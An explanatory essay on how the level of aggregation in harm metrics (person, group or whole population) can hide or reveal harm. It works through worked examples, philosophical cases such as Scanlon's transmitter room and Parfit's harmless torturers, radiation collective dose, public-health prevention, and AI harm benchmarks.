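# How the level of aggregation in harm metrics hides or reveals damage to groups

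## How a harm metric turns many people's losses into one number

A harm metric is a rule that turns who suffers harm, and how much, into a score. Regulators use harm metrics to decide which practices to forbid, and economists use them to track poverty. AI researchers use them to compare models or to write impact penalties, which reduce an AI agent's reward when it changes the world beyond its task. Most harm metrics start from a list with one entry per person and reduce it to a single number through operations such as dropping small entries, averaging within groups, squaring and adding. The aggregation level of a metric is the unit (person, group or whole population) at which it scores harm before combining the scores. Two metrics that use the same operations at different levels can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

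### One person's harm

A loss is always a loss compared with something, so the list needs a baseline, the state of affairs from which the metric measures harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default utility $d$, a level of well-being below which an outcome counts as bad for the person. Suppose an action causes outcome $o$, where some alternative would have led to $o'$. The harm is then

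$$\max(0,\ \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)),$$

where $u$ gives the utility of an outcome. In words, harm is the shortfall from the default or from what the alternative would have brought, whichever is lower, and it never drops below zero. If there are several alternatives, the largest shortfall counts. This puts a size on the yes-or-no definition that the same three gave in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022).

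Their example is a restaurant tip. The bill is \$100, the customary tip is 20%, and a tip of \$100 would be worth 1 to the waiter, so the default is 0.2. Alice has only \$5 in cash. Leaving all of it does the waiter no harm, because she could not have left more. If she leaves \$1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had \$30, she could leave \$20 without harming anyone, although \$30 would be better for the waiter.

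The choice of default can change which treatment a harm metric favours. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medication keeps her stable at utility 0.5, while surgery would either cure her (utility 1) or, with a small probability $p$, kill her (utility 0). If the default is full health, the medication causes 0.5 of harm and the surgery causes $p$ on average, so the surgery is less harmful. If she is used to life on the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and the surgery causes $0.5p$ on average, so the medication is less harmful, even though the medical facts are the same.

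In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) instead measure harm from a default action, such as giving no treatment. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. Measured from no treatment, the first drug harms nobody and the second harms the 10% of patients whom it kills and who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each drug with every alternative, including the other drug, which gives 16% and 20%. They object that with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues object that under a default utility, nothing anyone does to a person counts as harm if that person ends up at or above the default. They add that in medicine, a drug's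 harms are usually reported relative to a placebo or control group, not the best available treatment. Both objections seem right, and any metric will be open to one of them.

Whatever the baseline, the result is a list of numbers $h_1, \dots, h_n$, one per person, each zero or positive. Because gains count as zero, they can't offset other people's losses in the total. If a policy takes 1 unit of welfare from each of a thousand people and gives 1 unit to each of a thousand others, the changes in welfare add up to 0, but the harms add up to 1,000.

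### Three policies with the same total

A hypothetical population of 100,000 contains a group G of 10,000 people. Policy P takes 0.1 units from each member of G and nothing from anyone else. Policy Q takes 1 unit from each of 1,000 people, and policy R takes 100 units from each of 10 people. Q and R affect G only in proportion to its size, so G includes 100 of the people who lose under Q and one of those who lose under R. If a unit is worth \$100, each person affected loses \$10 under P, \$100 under Q, and \$10,000 under R.

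The common ways of combining the list are these:

- Total harm is the plain sum of every person's harm.
- The average is the total divided by the number of people.
- A worst-case rule scores an outcome only by the person (or group) who fares worst.
- The excess over a threshold adds up only the part of each person's harm that lies above a set level. With a per-person threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.4 counts as nothing and a loss of 2 counts as 1.5.
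- The sum of squares multiplies each person's harm by itself before adding, so that one loss of 10 weighs as much as a hundred losses of 1.
- The group gap is the average harm in a group minus the average harm in the whole population.

| Combining rule | Formula | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $\sum h_i$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average | $\frac{1}{n}\sum h_i$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
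| Worst-off person | $\max h_i$ | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| Excess over 0.5 | $\sum \max(0, h_i - 0.5)$ | 0 | 500 | 995 |
| Sum of squares | $\sum h_i^2$ | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Group gap for G | average in G − average overall | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The three policies have the same total and average loss. The next three rules all rank R worst and P mildest, but the gap between R and Q varies. R is twice as bad as Q by excess and a hundred times as bad by squares. Only the group gap ranks P worst. Counting the people whose loss exceeds 0.5 ranks Q worst, with 0 people under P, 1,000 under Q and 10 under R.

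Q's numbers come from Beckers and colleagues, who ask how people would feel if the 1,000 victims all came from one identifiable population instead of being spread at random. If they all belong to G, only the last row of the table changes, with Q's gap rising from 0 to 0.09, the same as P's. The gap therefore shows that the harm falls on G, but not whether it consists of ten thousand small losses or a thousand larger ones.

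Economists who study poverty have used most of these rules for decades. In *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) review their 1984 formula. Each person below the poverty line gets a score equal to their shortfall, as a share of the line, raised to a power α. Everyone else gets 0, and the measure is the average score over the population. Setting α to 0 gives the share of people who are poor, 1 gives the average shortfall and 2 gives the average squared shortfall. As α grows without limit, only the poorest person matters. Several of the rules in the table are therefore the same formula with different values of α. Whatever the value, the measure doesn't change when someone above the line loses income without falling below it, a property that Foster, Greer and Thorbecke accept as an axiom.

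The total and the average give the same result for P, Q and R only because the population is fixed. When the population changes, they can move in opposite directions. Foster and colleagues report that in sub-Saharan Africa the share of people living on less than \$1.25 a day fell from 53.4% in 1981 to 50.9% in 2005, while their number rose from 212 million to 388 million.

A popular compromise between the average and the worst case is to average over the worst few percent. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) do this for language models in *SHARP*. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models, had three models (two of them also among the eleven) grade the answers for harm, and compared each model's mean risk score with its mean over the worst 5% of prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro has a slightly higher mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower tail score (3.50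 against 3.78). They stress that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. Their published scores seem to show a milder difference, since both statistics rank the eleven models in the same order except for this pair. The scores are also calculated over prompts rather than people, so a high tail score does not show that any particular person fared badly.

Tail averages can also hide concentrated harm, as the three policies show. The worst-off 5% of the population is 5,000 people, and their average loss is 0.1 under P and 0.2 under both Q and R. A tail average is an ordinary average within the tail, so it dilutes harm that falls on far fewer than 5,000 people, just as an average over the whole population does.

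### The order of operations

If a metric simply adds up each person's harm, the total doesn't depend on how people are grouped. Under Q, group G loses 100 and everyone else loses 900. Under P, G loses 1,000 and everyone else loses 0. The total is 1,000 in both cases, and it would still be 1,000 if the population were divided differently.

A metric that applies a threshold or a square can still be split into subgroup scores if it transforms each person's loss before adding the results. The poverty measures have this property, called additive decomposability, which means that the overall score equals the average of the subgroup scores, weighted by each subgroup's share of the population. The property is less common than one might expect. An earlier poverty measure by the economist Amartya Sen weighted each poor person by their rank among the poor, which depends on who else is in the group,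 so an economist who used it on Malaysian data had to compare regions with a simple headcount instead.

The level of aggregation matters when a metric does some of its adding or averaging before it applies a threshold, squares the values or finds the worst case. In the next table, "group level" means that each member of G is assigned G's average harm, and everyone outside G is assigned the average for the rest, before any other calculation.

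| Rule and level | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares, person level | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Sum of squares, group level | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of squares, whole population | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst-off person | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| Worst-off group | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

P is the mildest at the person level and the worst at the group level, although neither anyone's loss nor the formula has changed. Thresholds can produce the same reversal. A per-person limit of 0.5 allows P and rules out Q and R, whereas a limit of 500 on the total harm to G rules out P (1,000) and allows Q and R (100 each). Averaging can also make P the worst. If the average for G and the average for everyone else count equally, the combined average is 0.05 for P and 0.01 for Q and R, because G has a tenth of the people but gets half the weight.

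*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) shows how much unfairness a group-level measure can miss. It uses a family of inequality indices that split exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. It calculates the between-group part as if everyone received their group's average. In its example of ten people in three groups, overall unfairness is 0.2 and the between-group part is 0.025, so seven eighths of the unfairness is within groups. Dividing the groups further never lowers the between-group part, which equals overall unfairness when each person is their own group.

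Statistical tests can also act as thresholds. In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) audit medical language models by presenting each patient's case in 13 versions, twelve with different combinations of race and gender and one with neither. For each of five fairness metrics, they first test whether the model's behaviour differs across the versions at all. If the result is not significant, the model scores a perfect 1.0 on that metric. Otherwise, they compare the groups one pair at a time and add up only the significant differences.

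Scoring statistically insignificant gaps as zero keeps chance differences among a dozen groups from adding up to apparent unfairness in a model that has none. But the size of gap that scores zero depends on how many cases the auditors have, and the two test sets hold 1,020 and 273. It also depends on the grouping. When Adappanavar and colleagues compare average predictions, they use a standard correction that requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows, so a gap needs stronger evidence to count when people are divided into finer subgroups.

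### Two failures and three positions

A metric can hide thinly spread harm, which is large in total but very small for each person who bears it. For example, P takes 1,000 units from G but scores 0 under a per-person threshold of 0.5. Metrics can also hide concentrated harm, which is severe for a few people and absent for the rest. R ruins ten people, but the average harm is 0.01, the same as if a policy took 0.01 units from everyone in the population.

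Lawmakers have run into both. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Congress in 1980 that trivial harms do not make a business practice unfair, but added in a footnote that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". On that reading, P could qualify. California took the opposite approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on developers of the most powerful AI models. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over \$1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. For injuries, this definition sets a severity threshold for each person, counts the people who meet it, and applies a second threshold to the count for each incident. If a unit of harm is a serious injury, Q passes the second threshold when its 1,000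 victims are injured in one incident, but not when they are injured in twenty incidents of 50 people each.

Detecting thinly spread harm also requires records from many people. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual complaints about an AI system can identify a disproportionately harmed subgroup only once someone pools them and describes them statistically. The paper bases its approach on VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, whose monitors look for patterns across reports rather than treating any single report as the event of concern.

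People who design or criticise harm metrics tend to start from one of three positions. Some hold that harm happens to persons, so a metric should measure what each individual loses before combining anything. Others would only add up everyone's harm, because they think a loss should count even if it is small or shared by many people. The rest compare groups, because a total can stay the same while the burden shifts onto people who already have something in common. Beckers and colleagues lean this way when they add a penalty for disproportionate harm to a group.

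## The case for measuring harm person by person

Under policy P, ten thousand people each lose \$10, so together they lose \$100,000, but no one person loses that amount. Philosophers who want to measure harm person by person argue that every loss belongs to someone, so a total that no one bears is not a further harm. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek argued that many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine.

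Adding up harms and benefits makes more sense within one person's life than across several. The protection from a vaccination can make up for a sore arm, but only if the same person gets both. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), accused utilitarians, who judge actions by total welfare, of ignoring this difference and reasoning about a whole society as if it were one person. The disputed step is combining different people's benefits or burdens into one total, which van Gils calls interpersonal aggregation in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism* (2019).

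### One grave loss against many small ones

The best-known case comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm and crushed his hand, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, whether one million or a hundred million people are watching.

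Scanlon's reason comes from his general theory, contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if any principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf. Jones can object to a principle that lets his colleagues wait, because it leaves him with an hour of shocks. Any viewer's strongest objection to the opposite principle is that they would miss a quarter of an hour of football. A larger audience means more people have this complaint, without making anyone's complaint stronger. Van Gils cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, who reports that an interest in aggregation first led Scanlon to contractualism.

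Regulators face a less dramatic version of this problem. In a 2023 study that *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2024) reviews, Finkel and Johnson imagine a policy that would remove a 1-in-100 risk of death from 1,000 people, at a cost of \$1 each to 100 million others. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. But the policy saves ten lives for \$100 million, so an analyst would reject it only if they valued a life at less than \$10 million. Finkel and Johnson think the decision should not depend on that figure. They look for a level of individual risk or cost that is too small to matter and a level that is intolerable, and they would give intolerable effects paramount, though not infinite, weight. Their surveys support a common regulatory convention that a risk of one in a million is too small to matter.

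Counting only the strongest complaint on each side applies a worst-case rule to losses. Some AI researchers have also built this rule into agents' rewards. With this rule, nobody has to decide how many missed matches are as bad as an hour of electric shocks, but the number of people harmed no longer matters. The score is the same whether one person loses 100 or a thousand people each lose 100. Taurek accepted something close to this, and said he would toss a coin if he had to choose between saving one stranger and saving five.

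Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally serious losses. Suppose rescuers can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol, and all three will otherwise die. Ann's claim and Bob's claim balance. If the rescuers then toss a coin, Carol's presence has made no difference, and she can reasonably object to that. A metric can break ties in a similar way by comparing the worst-off person under each policy, then the second worst-off, and so on until the policies differ. But it still ranks a policy that takes 99 units from everybody above one that takes 100 from a single person, which few people would accept.

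### When smaller harms may add up

Most people who would free Jones also think that the number of people harmed can matter when individual losses are unequal but not vastly so. If a rescue team can either save one person's life or prevent a thousand people from losing both legs, it seems wrong to ignore the thousand. Scanlon himself suggests that a smaller harm may count against a larger one if it is serious enough to be relevant. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposes that a harm is relevant to a stranger's death if the person facing that harm could permissibly avoid it instead of saving the stranger. Losing both legs would probably count as relevant, but missing a football match would not.

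Campbell Brown, in *Is Close Enough Good Enough?* (2020), calls this compromise the Close Enough View. It holds that harms may add up against a larger harm when, and only when, they are similar enough to it in size. Brown sets out several mathematically precise versions and finds problems with them. One well-known difficulty appears as soon as there are three options, and a version of the three policies can illustrate it. Let harms be close enough if the smaller is at least a hundredth of the larger, and change how many people two of the policies affect:

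| Policy | People affected | Loss per person | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Q, enlarged | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| P, enlarged | 40,000 | 0.1 | 4,000 |

Q is worse than R because each of its losses is just large enough to count against R's, and their total is higher. P is worse than Q for the same reason. But R is worse than P, because each of P's losses is only a thousandth the size of one of R's, which is too small to count against it. A regulator who compares the policies in pairs can't identify the least harmful one, because each is worse than one of the others.

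Van Gils concedes that any version of this approach works only with no more than two groups of competing claimants. He advises followers of Scanlon to give up the verdict about Jones in exchange for a theory that can handle any number of groups. That seems a large sacrifice for a rescuer, who often faces just two options, but it seems worthwhile for a harm metric, since a metric that can't rank three policies is of little use.

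### What squares and thresholds leave out

Harm metrics usually favour grave losses in a simpler way, by squaring each person's loss or ignoring losses below a threshold. Suppose $n$ people each lose $e$. If the metric squares each loss and then adds, the score is $ne^2$. If it adds up the group's losses first and squares the total, the score is $(ne)^2 = n^2e^2$. The ratio is

$$\frac{n^2e^2}{ne^2} = n,$$

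so the person-level score is smaller by a factor equal to the number of people. (If the losses are unequal, the factor lies somewhere between 1 and $n$.)

For policy P, $n$ is 10,000 and $e$ is 0.1. The person-level score is 100, while the square of the group's total is 1,000,000. The earlier table gave P only 100 at the group level because it assigned each member of G the group's average loss instead of squaring the total.

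If $n$ people each suffer harm $e$, the total harm is $T = ne$ and the person-level score is $T^2/n$, so the score shrinks as the same total is spread over more people. A loss of 1,000 units spread evenly over a million people scores 1, the same as one person losing a single unit.

Someone who thinks like Scanlon will reply that this is the purpose of squaring. The reply has some force, because the group-level score isn't neutral either. It quadruples when the number of people doubles, and it halves if an analyst splits G into two groups of 5,000. Only the plain total gives a loss the same weight however many others share it.

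A per-person threshold discounts small losses more heavily than squaring does. With a threshold of 0.5, P's score would stay at 0 even if a billion people lost 0.1 each. The sum of squares for those losses would be 10 million, a hundred times R's score.

Squaring therefore doesn't deliver Scanlon's verdict. Suppose Jones's hour of shocks counts as 1,000 units and each viewer's missed football as 0.1. Jones contributes 1,000,000 to the sum of squares and each viewer contributes 0.01, so above 100 million viewers the sum is lower if his colleagues wait. With a threshold of 0.5, each viewer's loss counts as zero, so rescuing Jones immediately gives the lower total however many people are watching.

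### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit made the main objection to ignoring tiny harms in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer just as much, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

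If each victim's pain comes to 100 units, each press adds 0.1 units to each of a thousand people, the same harm that P does to each member of G. A metric that applies a per-person threshold of 0.5 to each torturer's act gives all thousand torturers a score of zero, even though the victims suffer 100,000 units in total. Parfit concludes that ignoring small or imperceptible effects is a mistake, and that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

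Parfit thinks pain can get worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice, and it is hard to see how else the pain from a thousand presses could build up. The opposing response, that an effect nobody can notice isn't a harm, implies that the presses leave the victim in agony though none of them does any harm.

Shelly Kagan gives another response in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He argues that if a victim would report mild pain at the start and severe pain at the end, some press must change the report, and each torturer has a chance of making that press. If one press in a thousand causes all 100 units of a victim's pain, the expected harm per press is still 0.1. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that the change may have no sharp boundary, so perhaps no single press makes the difference. Even if Kagan is right, a threshold on expected harm still scores every torturer at zero,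 and a threshold on actual harm counts only the press that changed each victim's report.

The better defence is to apply the threshold to the total harm each person suffers. Each victim then counts for 99.5, and the metric no longer misses the torture. Scanlon can say something similar, since he assesses principles for everyone's behaviour rather than single acts, and any victim could reject a principle that lets all thousand torturers press their buttons. So Parfit's case is decisive against scoring acts one at a time, but it doesn't refute measuring harm person by person. It also doesn't show that P should count, because each member of G loses only 0.1 in total. Anyone who thinks P is a serious harm has to defend adding up losses across people.

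### Individual limits and collective dose

Radiation protection works with both levels. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent advisory body whose recommendations underlie nearly all national rules in the field. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), usually called Publication 103, sets out its current framework. One principle caps the total dose that any individual, other than a patient in medical treatment, may receive from regulated sources in planned situations. For members of the public, the cap is 1 millisievert a year. (The sievert is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for its effect on the body.) This is a threshold on what each person receives from many sources, much like the repair needed in the torturers example.

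A separate principle, optimisation, requires operators to keep the likelihood of exposure, the size of individual doses and the number of people exposed as low as reasonably achievable. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Homma, Le Guen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two principles as separate tests. The first is whether the doses are tolerable for those who receive them, and the second is whether they are as low as is reasonable.

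Optimisation makes use of collective dose, which ICRPaedia defines as the number of people exposed multiplied by their average dose. The unit is the man-sievert. ICRP puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable effects at about 5% per sievert, and assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose even at low doses. With these two assumptions, anyone can turn a collective dose into a number of deaths. Suppose 100 million people each receive 10 microsieverts, a hundredth of the annual limit:

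$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001\ \text{Sv} = 1{,}000\ \text{man-Sv}, \qquad 1{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50\ \text{deaths}.$$

The exposure is negligible when measured person by person. Each person's risk is 0.00001 × 0.05, or 1 in 2 million. The US Clean Air Act requires regulators to consider tighter limits on cancer-causing air pollutants when the risk to the most exposed individual reaches 1 in a million, which is twice as high.

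ICRP advises against this sum, particularly against calculating cancer deaths from trivial individual doses. It regards collective dose as a tool for comparing technologies and protective measures, mainly for workers, and considers it inappropriate for projecting risks. Its reasons are mostly scientific. Such estimates are biologically and statistically very uncertain, and they depend on caveats that people tend to leave out when they quote the result.

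If a quarter of the 100 million people die of cancer anyway, chance could easily move the number of cancer deaths by 4,000 in either direction, so no study could detect 50 extra deaths. But uncertainty about an effect is a poor reason to count it as zero. If there is an even chance that such small doses do nothing, the expected number of extra deaths is still 25.

Some critics of collective dose are more confident that small doses are harmless. Thomas, in *Collective Dose Fallacy*, compares radiation to aspirin. A hundred tablets will kill one person, but if a hundred people take one tablet each, nobody dies, because the body copes with small amounts. If radiation has a safe level too, the sum gives the wrong number of deaths, and no ethical question remains. Sumner and Gilmour (1995), in *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory*, thought it increasingly likely that radiation has no safe level,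 and ICRP's own assumption that risk is proportional to dose also implies that there is none.

Sumner and Gilmour then ask what follows if small doses do kill. Their example is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that the Sellafield nuclear site in England was allowed to release. One year's discharge at the permitted limit would give the world's population a collective dose of 123 man-sieverts. That is about 27 billionths of a sievert per person, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of what people receive every year from natural sources. Yet the discharge could cause six fatal cancers. Sumner and Gilmour compare it to a gunman who has vowed to kill one Londoner at random. Each Londoner's risk is one in several million, but nobody would conclude that the police should ignore him.

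The gunman, unlike a nuclear operator, wants someone to die, but comparing the two shows an ambiguity in measuring harm person by person. Before the shooting, each Londoner faces only a tiny risk, so a metric based on individual risks counts no one as badly treated. A metric based on outcomes counts one grave harm, because one Londoner is killed. The 50 deaths in the radiation sum are grave harms too, and each victim would have at least as strong a complaint as Jones. So a person who refuses to let many trivial losses outweigh a grave one can consistently accept the sum, as long as the small doses do kill people. Policy P is different because everyone's loss is certain and no one loses more than \$10.

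Sumner and Gilmour also reply to several arguments for disregarding such deaths:

- A British minister compared about 25 deaths from nuclear test fallout with the country's 130,000 or so annual cancer deaths. They answer that any number looks small next to a large enough one.
- Officials pointed out that nobody can attribute the deaths to particular people. Sumner and Gilmour expect that geneticists may one day identify cancers caused by radiation, and they doubt that a moral argument can be sound if a laboratory test could overturn it.
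- One commentator objected that Sellafield had spent £500 million on a treatment plant to prevent two theoretical deaths a year, and could have spent the money better elsewhere. They reply that the savings would probably not have gone to better causes.

The last objection is stronger than their reply suggests. Without an estimate of total deaths, nobody could tell whether £500 million was a sensible price, so the total is useful even to people who think regulators overspend on tiny risks.

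Fairlie and Sumner (*In defence of collective dose*, 2000) defend the measure against proposals that would have left little room for it, objecting to a focus on individual doses that excludes risks to society as a whole. *Collective dose equivalent*, an article in a British radiation protection bulletin, considers the compromise of leaving trivial doses out of the sum. But this again applies a threshold to each person, and any cut-off above 10 microsieverts would reduce the count from 50 deaths to zero.

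ICRP has since restated its support for collective dose in its approved role, calling it a valuable tool for optimising the protection of workers and the public (ICRP, 2021). It is also carrying out a larger review that will lead to a replacement for Publication 103. According to ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation*, the commission has essentially finished choosing the topics to review, and its task groups are now working through them. ICRP expects the process to take several years, and the advice against the sum still applies until it ends.

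### Averaging over the worst-off

A tail average equals the ordinary average if the tail includes everyone, and the worst case if it includes only one person. How it ranks the three original policies therefore depends on the size of the tail. Among the worst-off 10 people, the average loss is 0.1 under P, 1 under Q and 100 under R. Among the worst-off 1,000, Q and R tie at 1, and among the worst-off 10,000, all three policies tie at 0.1.

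The same dependence on numbers appears in Jones's case. With his loss at 1,000 units and each viewer's at 0.1, the rules tell his colleagues to keep the match on the air once the audience passes these sizes:

| Rule | Audience above which Jones must wait |
|---|---|
| Total harm | 10,000 |
| Average over the worst-off 5% | 200,000 |
| Sum of squares | 100 million |
| Excess over 0.5 | never |
| Worst-off person | never |

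A metric based on the 5% tail protects Jones against an audience twenty times larger than the plain total does, but every World Cup match has more viewers than that, so the metric still puts the viewers ahead of him. Someone who agrees with Scanlon has little reason to be satisfied with that result.

In practice, a tail average may also add less to the ordinary average than its supporters hope. In the SHARP study by Abhishek and colleagues, ranking the eleven language models by tail score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their simple mean probability of causing any harm (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers give GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat as an example of a decision that the tail score would change, since the models have similar means (1.21 and 1.30) and tail scores of 5.29 and 5.73. But these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures,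 and the study's own statistical test can't reliably separate their tail scores.

The agreement is unsurprising, because a few bad answers already contribute much of the mean. The worst 5% of prompts account for about a fifth of the mean score for the riskiest model, Llama 3.1 405B, and more than half for the safest, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tail score is still useful for setting a limit on severe failure, one of the uses Abhishek and colleagues propose.

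Their scoring also favours severity before they take any tail average. When they grade an answer for bias, they give a weight of 0.65 to the intensity of the bias and 0.35 to the share of bias categories it touches. They explain that severe bias against a few groups may matter more than mild bias against many, and they call this a value judgement that others may reasonably reject.

Because the tail consists of prompts rather than people, it can also miss harm that is spread thinly. If a model were slightly unfair to the same group in hundreds of answers, none of those answers might be bad enough to reach the tail, even though people in the group would encounter the unfairness repeatedly.

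## The case for adding harm up across everyone

A total counts every unit of harm, however small each person's share, so it includes all the harm from policy P, which a per-person threshold misses.

Among metrics that score each person separately and then add the scores, only the plain total has this property. Let $\varphi(h)$ be the score for a loss of $h$. If it makes no difference whether one person loses $a + b$ or two people lose $a$ and $b$, then

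$$\varphi(a+b) = \varphi(a) + \varphi(b).$$

The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are multiples of $h$, which give the plain total in some unit. Squaring fails because $(a+b)^2$ is larger than $a^2 + b^2$. A threshold of 0.5 fails because two losses of 0.4 count as 0, while one loss of 0.8 counts as 0.3.

A total also stays the same however the groups are drawn. A limit of 500 units per group, by contrast, rules out P only if G counts as one group. If an analyst splits G into three groups of about 3,333 people, each group loses about 333 units and P meets the limit. A regulator who expects companies to choose groupings that suit them therefore has a practical reason to prefer totals.

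### Many people at small risk

Public health supplies the standard evidence that small individual effects can matter in total. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, used figures on Down's syndrome, which becomes more likely as mothers get older. For every 100,000 births, his rates give roughly these numbers:

| Mother's age | Births | Cases | Share of all cases |
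|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78,000 | 55 | 51% |
| 30 to 39 | 21,000 | 39 | 36% |
| 40 and over | 1,000 | 14 | 13% |

Mothers aged 40 and over have about twenty times the risk of mothers under 30, but they are so few that they account for far fewer cases. A programme that ignored risks below 1 in 100 would miss 87% of cases.

Rose concludes that a preventive measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. He calls this the prevention paradox. He calculates from a long-running American heart study that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm of mercury would cut deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. Most people would have been fine for years anyway, so few would notice any benefit.

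The same arithmetic applies to the side effects of prevention. Rose describes a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about 1 in 1,000 users a year. He warns that risks this small may be impossible to detect, even when they determine whether a mass programme does more good than harm.

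Rose also explains why comparisons within a population can miss a harm that everyone shares. If everybody smoked twenty cigarettes a day, comparing sick people with healthy ones would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only susceptibility would differ between them. Group gaps can miss shared harm too. A policy that took 0.1 units from all 100,000 people would do ten times as much total harm as P, but every group gap would be zero.

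But a total can also miss a shared harm if the baseline is wrong. Rose complains that doctors define normal blood pressure by what is common locally. If an analyst measures each person's harm from the local average, a harm that affects everyone equally is recorded as zero for each person and adds nothing to the total.

P requires that small losses can add up to something serious, but Rose's examples show only that small risks can add up to many serious illnesses. Someone who thinks that only grave harms matter can accept all of Rose's sums, just as they can accept estimates of cancer deaths from a collective radiation dose.

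### Rates and counts in chatbot use

Reporting a total as a low rate can make a large number of people easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company called such conversations extremely rare and gave no head counts.

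The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the rates by roughly 800 million weekly users to get about 560,000 and 1.2 million people every week. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the 800 million figure comes from OpenAI's chief executive.

ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI reported more than a billion users in August 2026, according to *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If a billion people used it weekly, the 2025 rates would give 700,000 and 1.5 million people. But the August figure may not be weekly, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

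The rate also depends on whether OpenAI divides by users or messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the rate per user. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appear among 0.15% of users but in 0.03% of messages. The number of people counted also depends on the period. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the count for a year would also be 560,000, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million.

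Counts can include many false cases, because even a tiny error rate adds up in a huge population. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users without symptoms, about 400,000 of 800 million people would be false positives, which is most of the 560,000 cases counted.

The counts also don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been ill or suicidal without it, and some may have got useful help from it. A harm total would need to compare how they fared with how they would have fared without ChatGPT. OpenAI estimates that a model update cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but that percentage alone isn't enough to work out how many remain.

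Averages raise a similar problem. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours straight. We can learn little about those users from the average of under 15 minutes. If a service had 10 million teenage users, 2% of them would be 200,000 people.

### Headaches, deaths and small risks

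To show that P is serious, a defender of totals has to argue that minor losses can outweigh a grave one. The philosopher Alastair Norcross tries to do this without assuming from the start that harms to different people add up. Beckers and colleagues discuss his argument, which compares three events:

- **A:** one person dies prematurely.
- **B:** five million people each have a moderate headache.
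- **C:** five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Most people think A is worse than B, and would still think so if B involved many more headaches. They also think C is worse than A. Norcross imagines a poisonous gas that exposes the people of a city to this risk. On average five of them will die, and if the risks are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least two will die.

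But B seems worse than C. It seems reasonable for five million people with headaches to each drive out to buy medication, even if the drive carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. So A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A, which is inconsistent. Norcross gives up the first judgement and accepts that enough headaches are worse than a death.

The argument is powerful because no step requires weighing one person's headache against another person's life. People compare B with C by weighing each person's headache against a risk to that same person, and they compare C with A by weighing deaths against a death.

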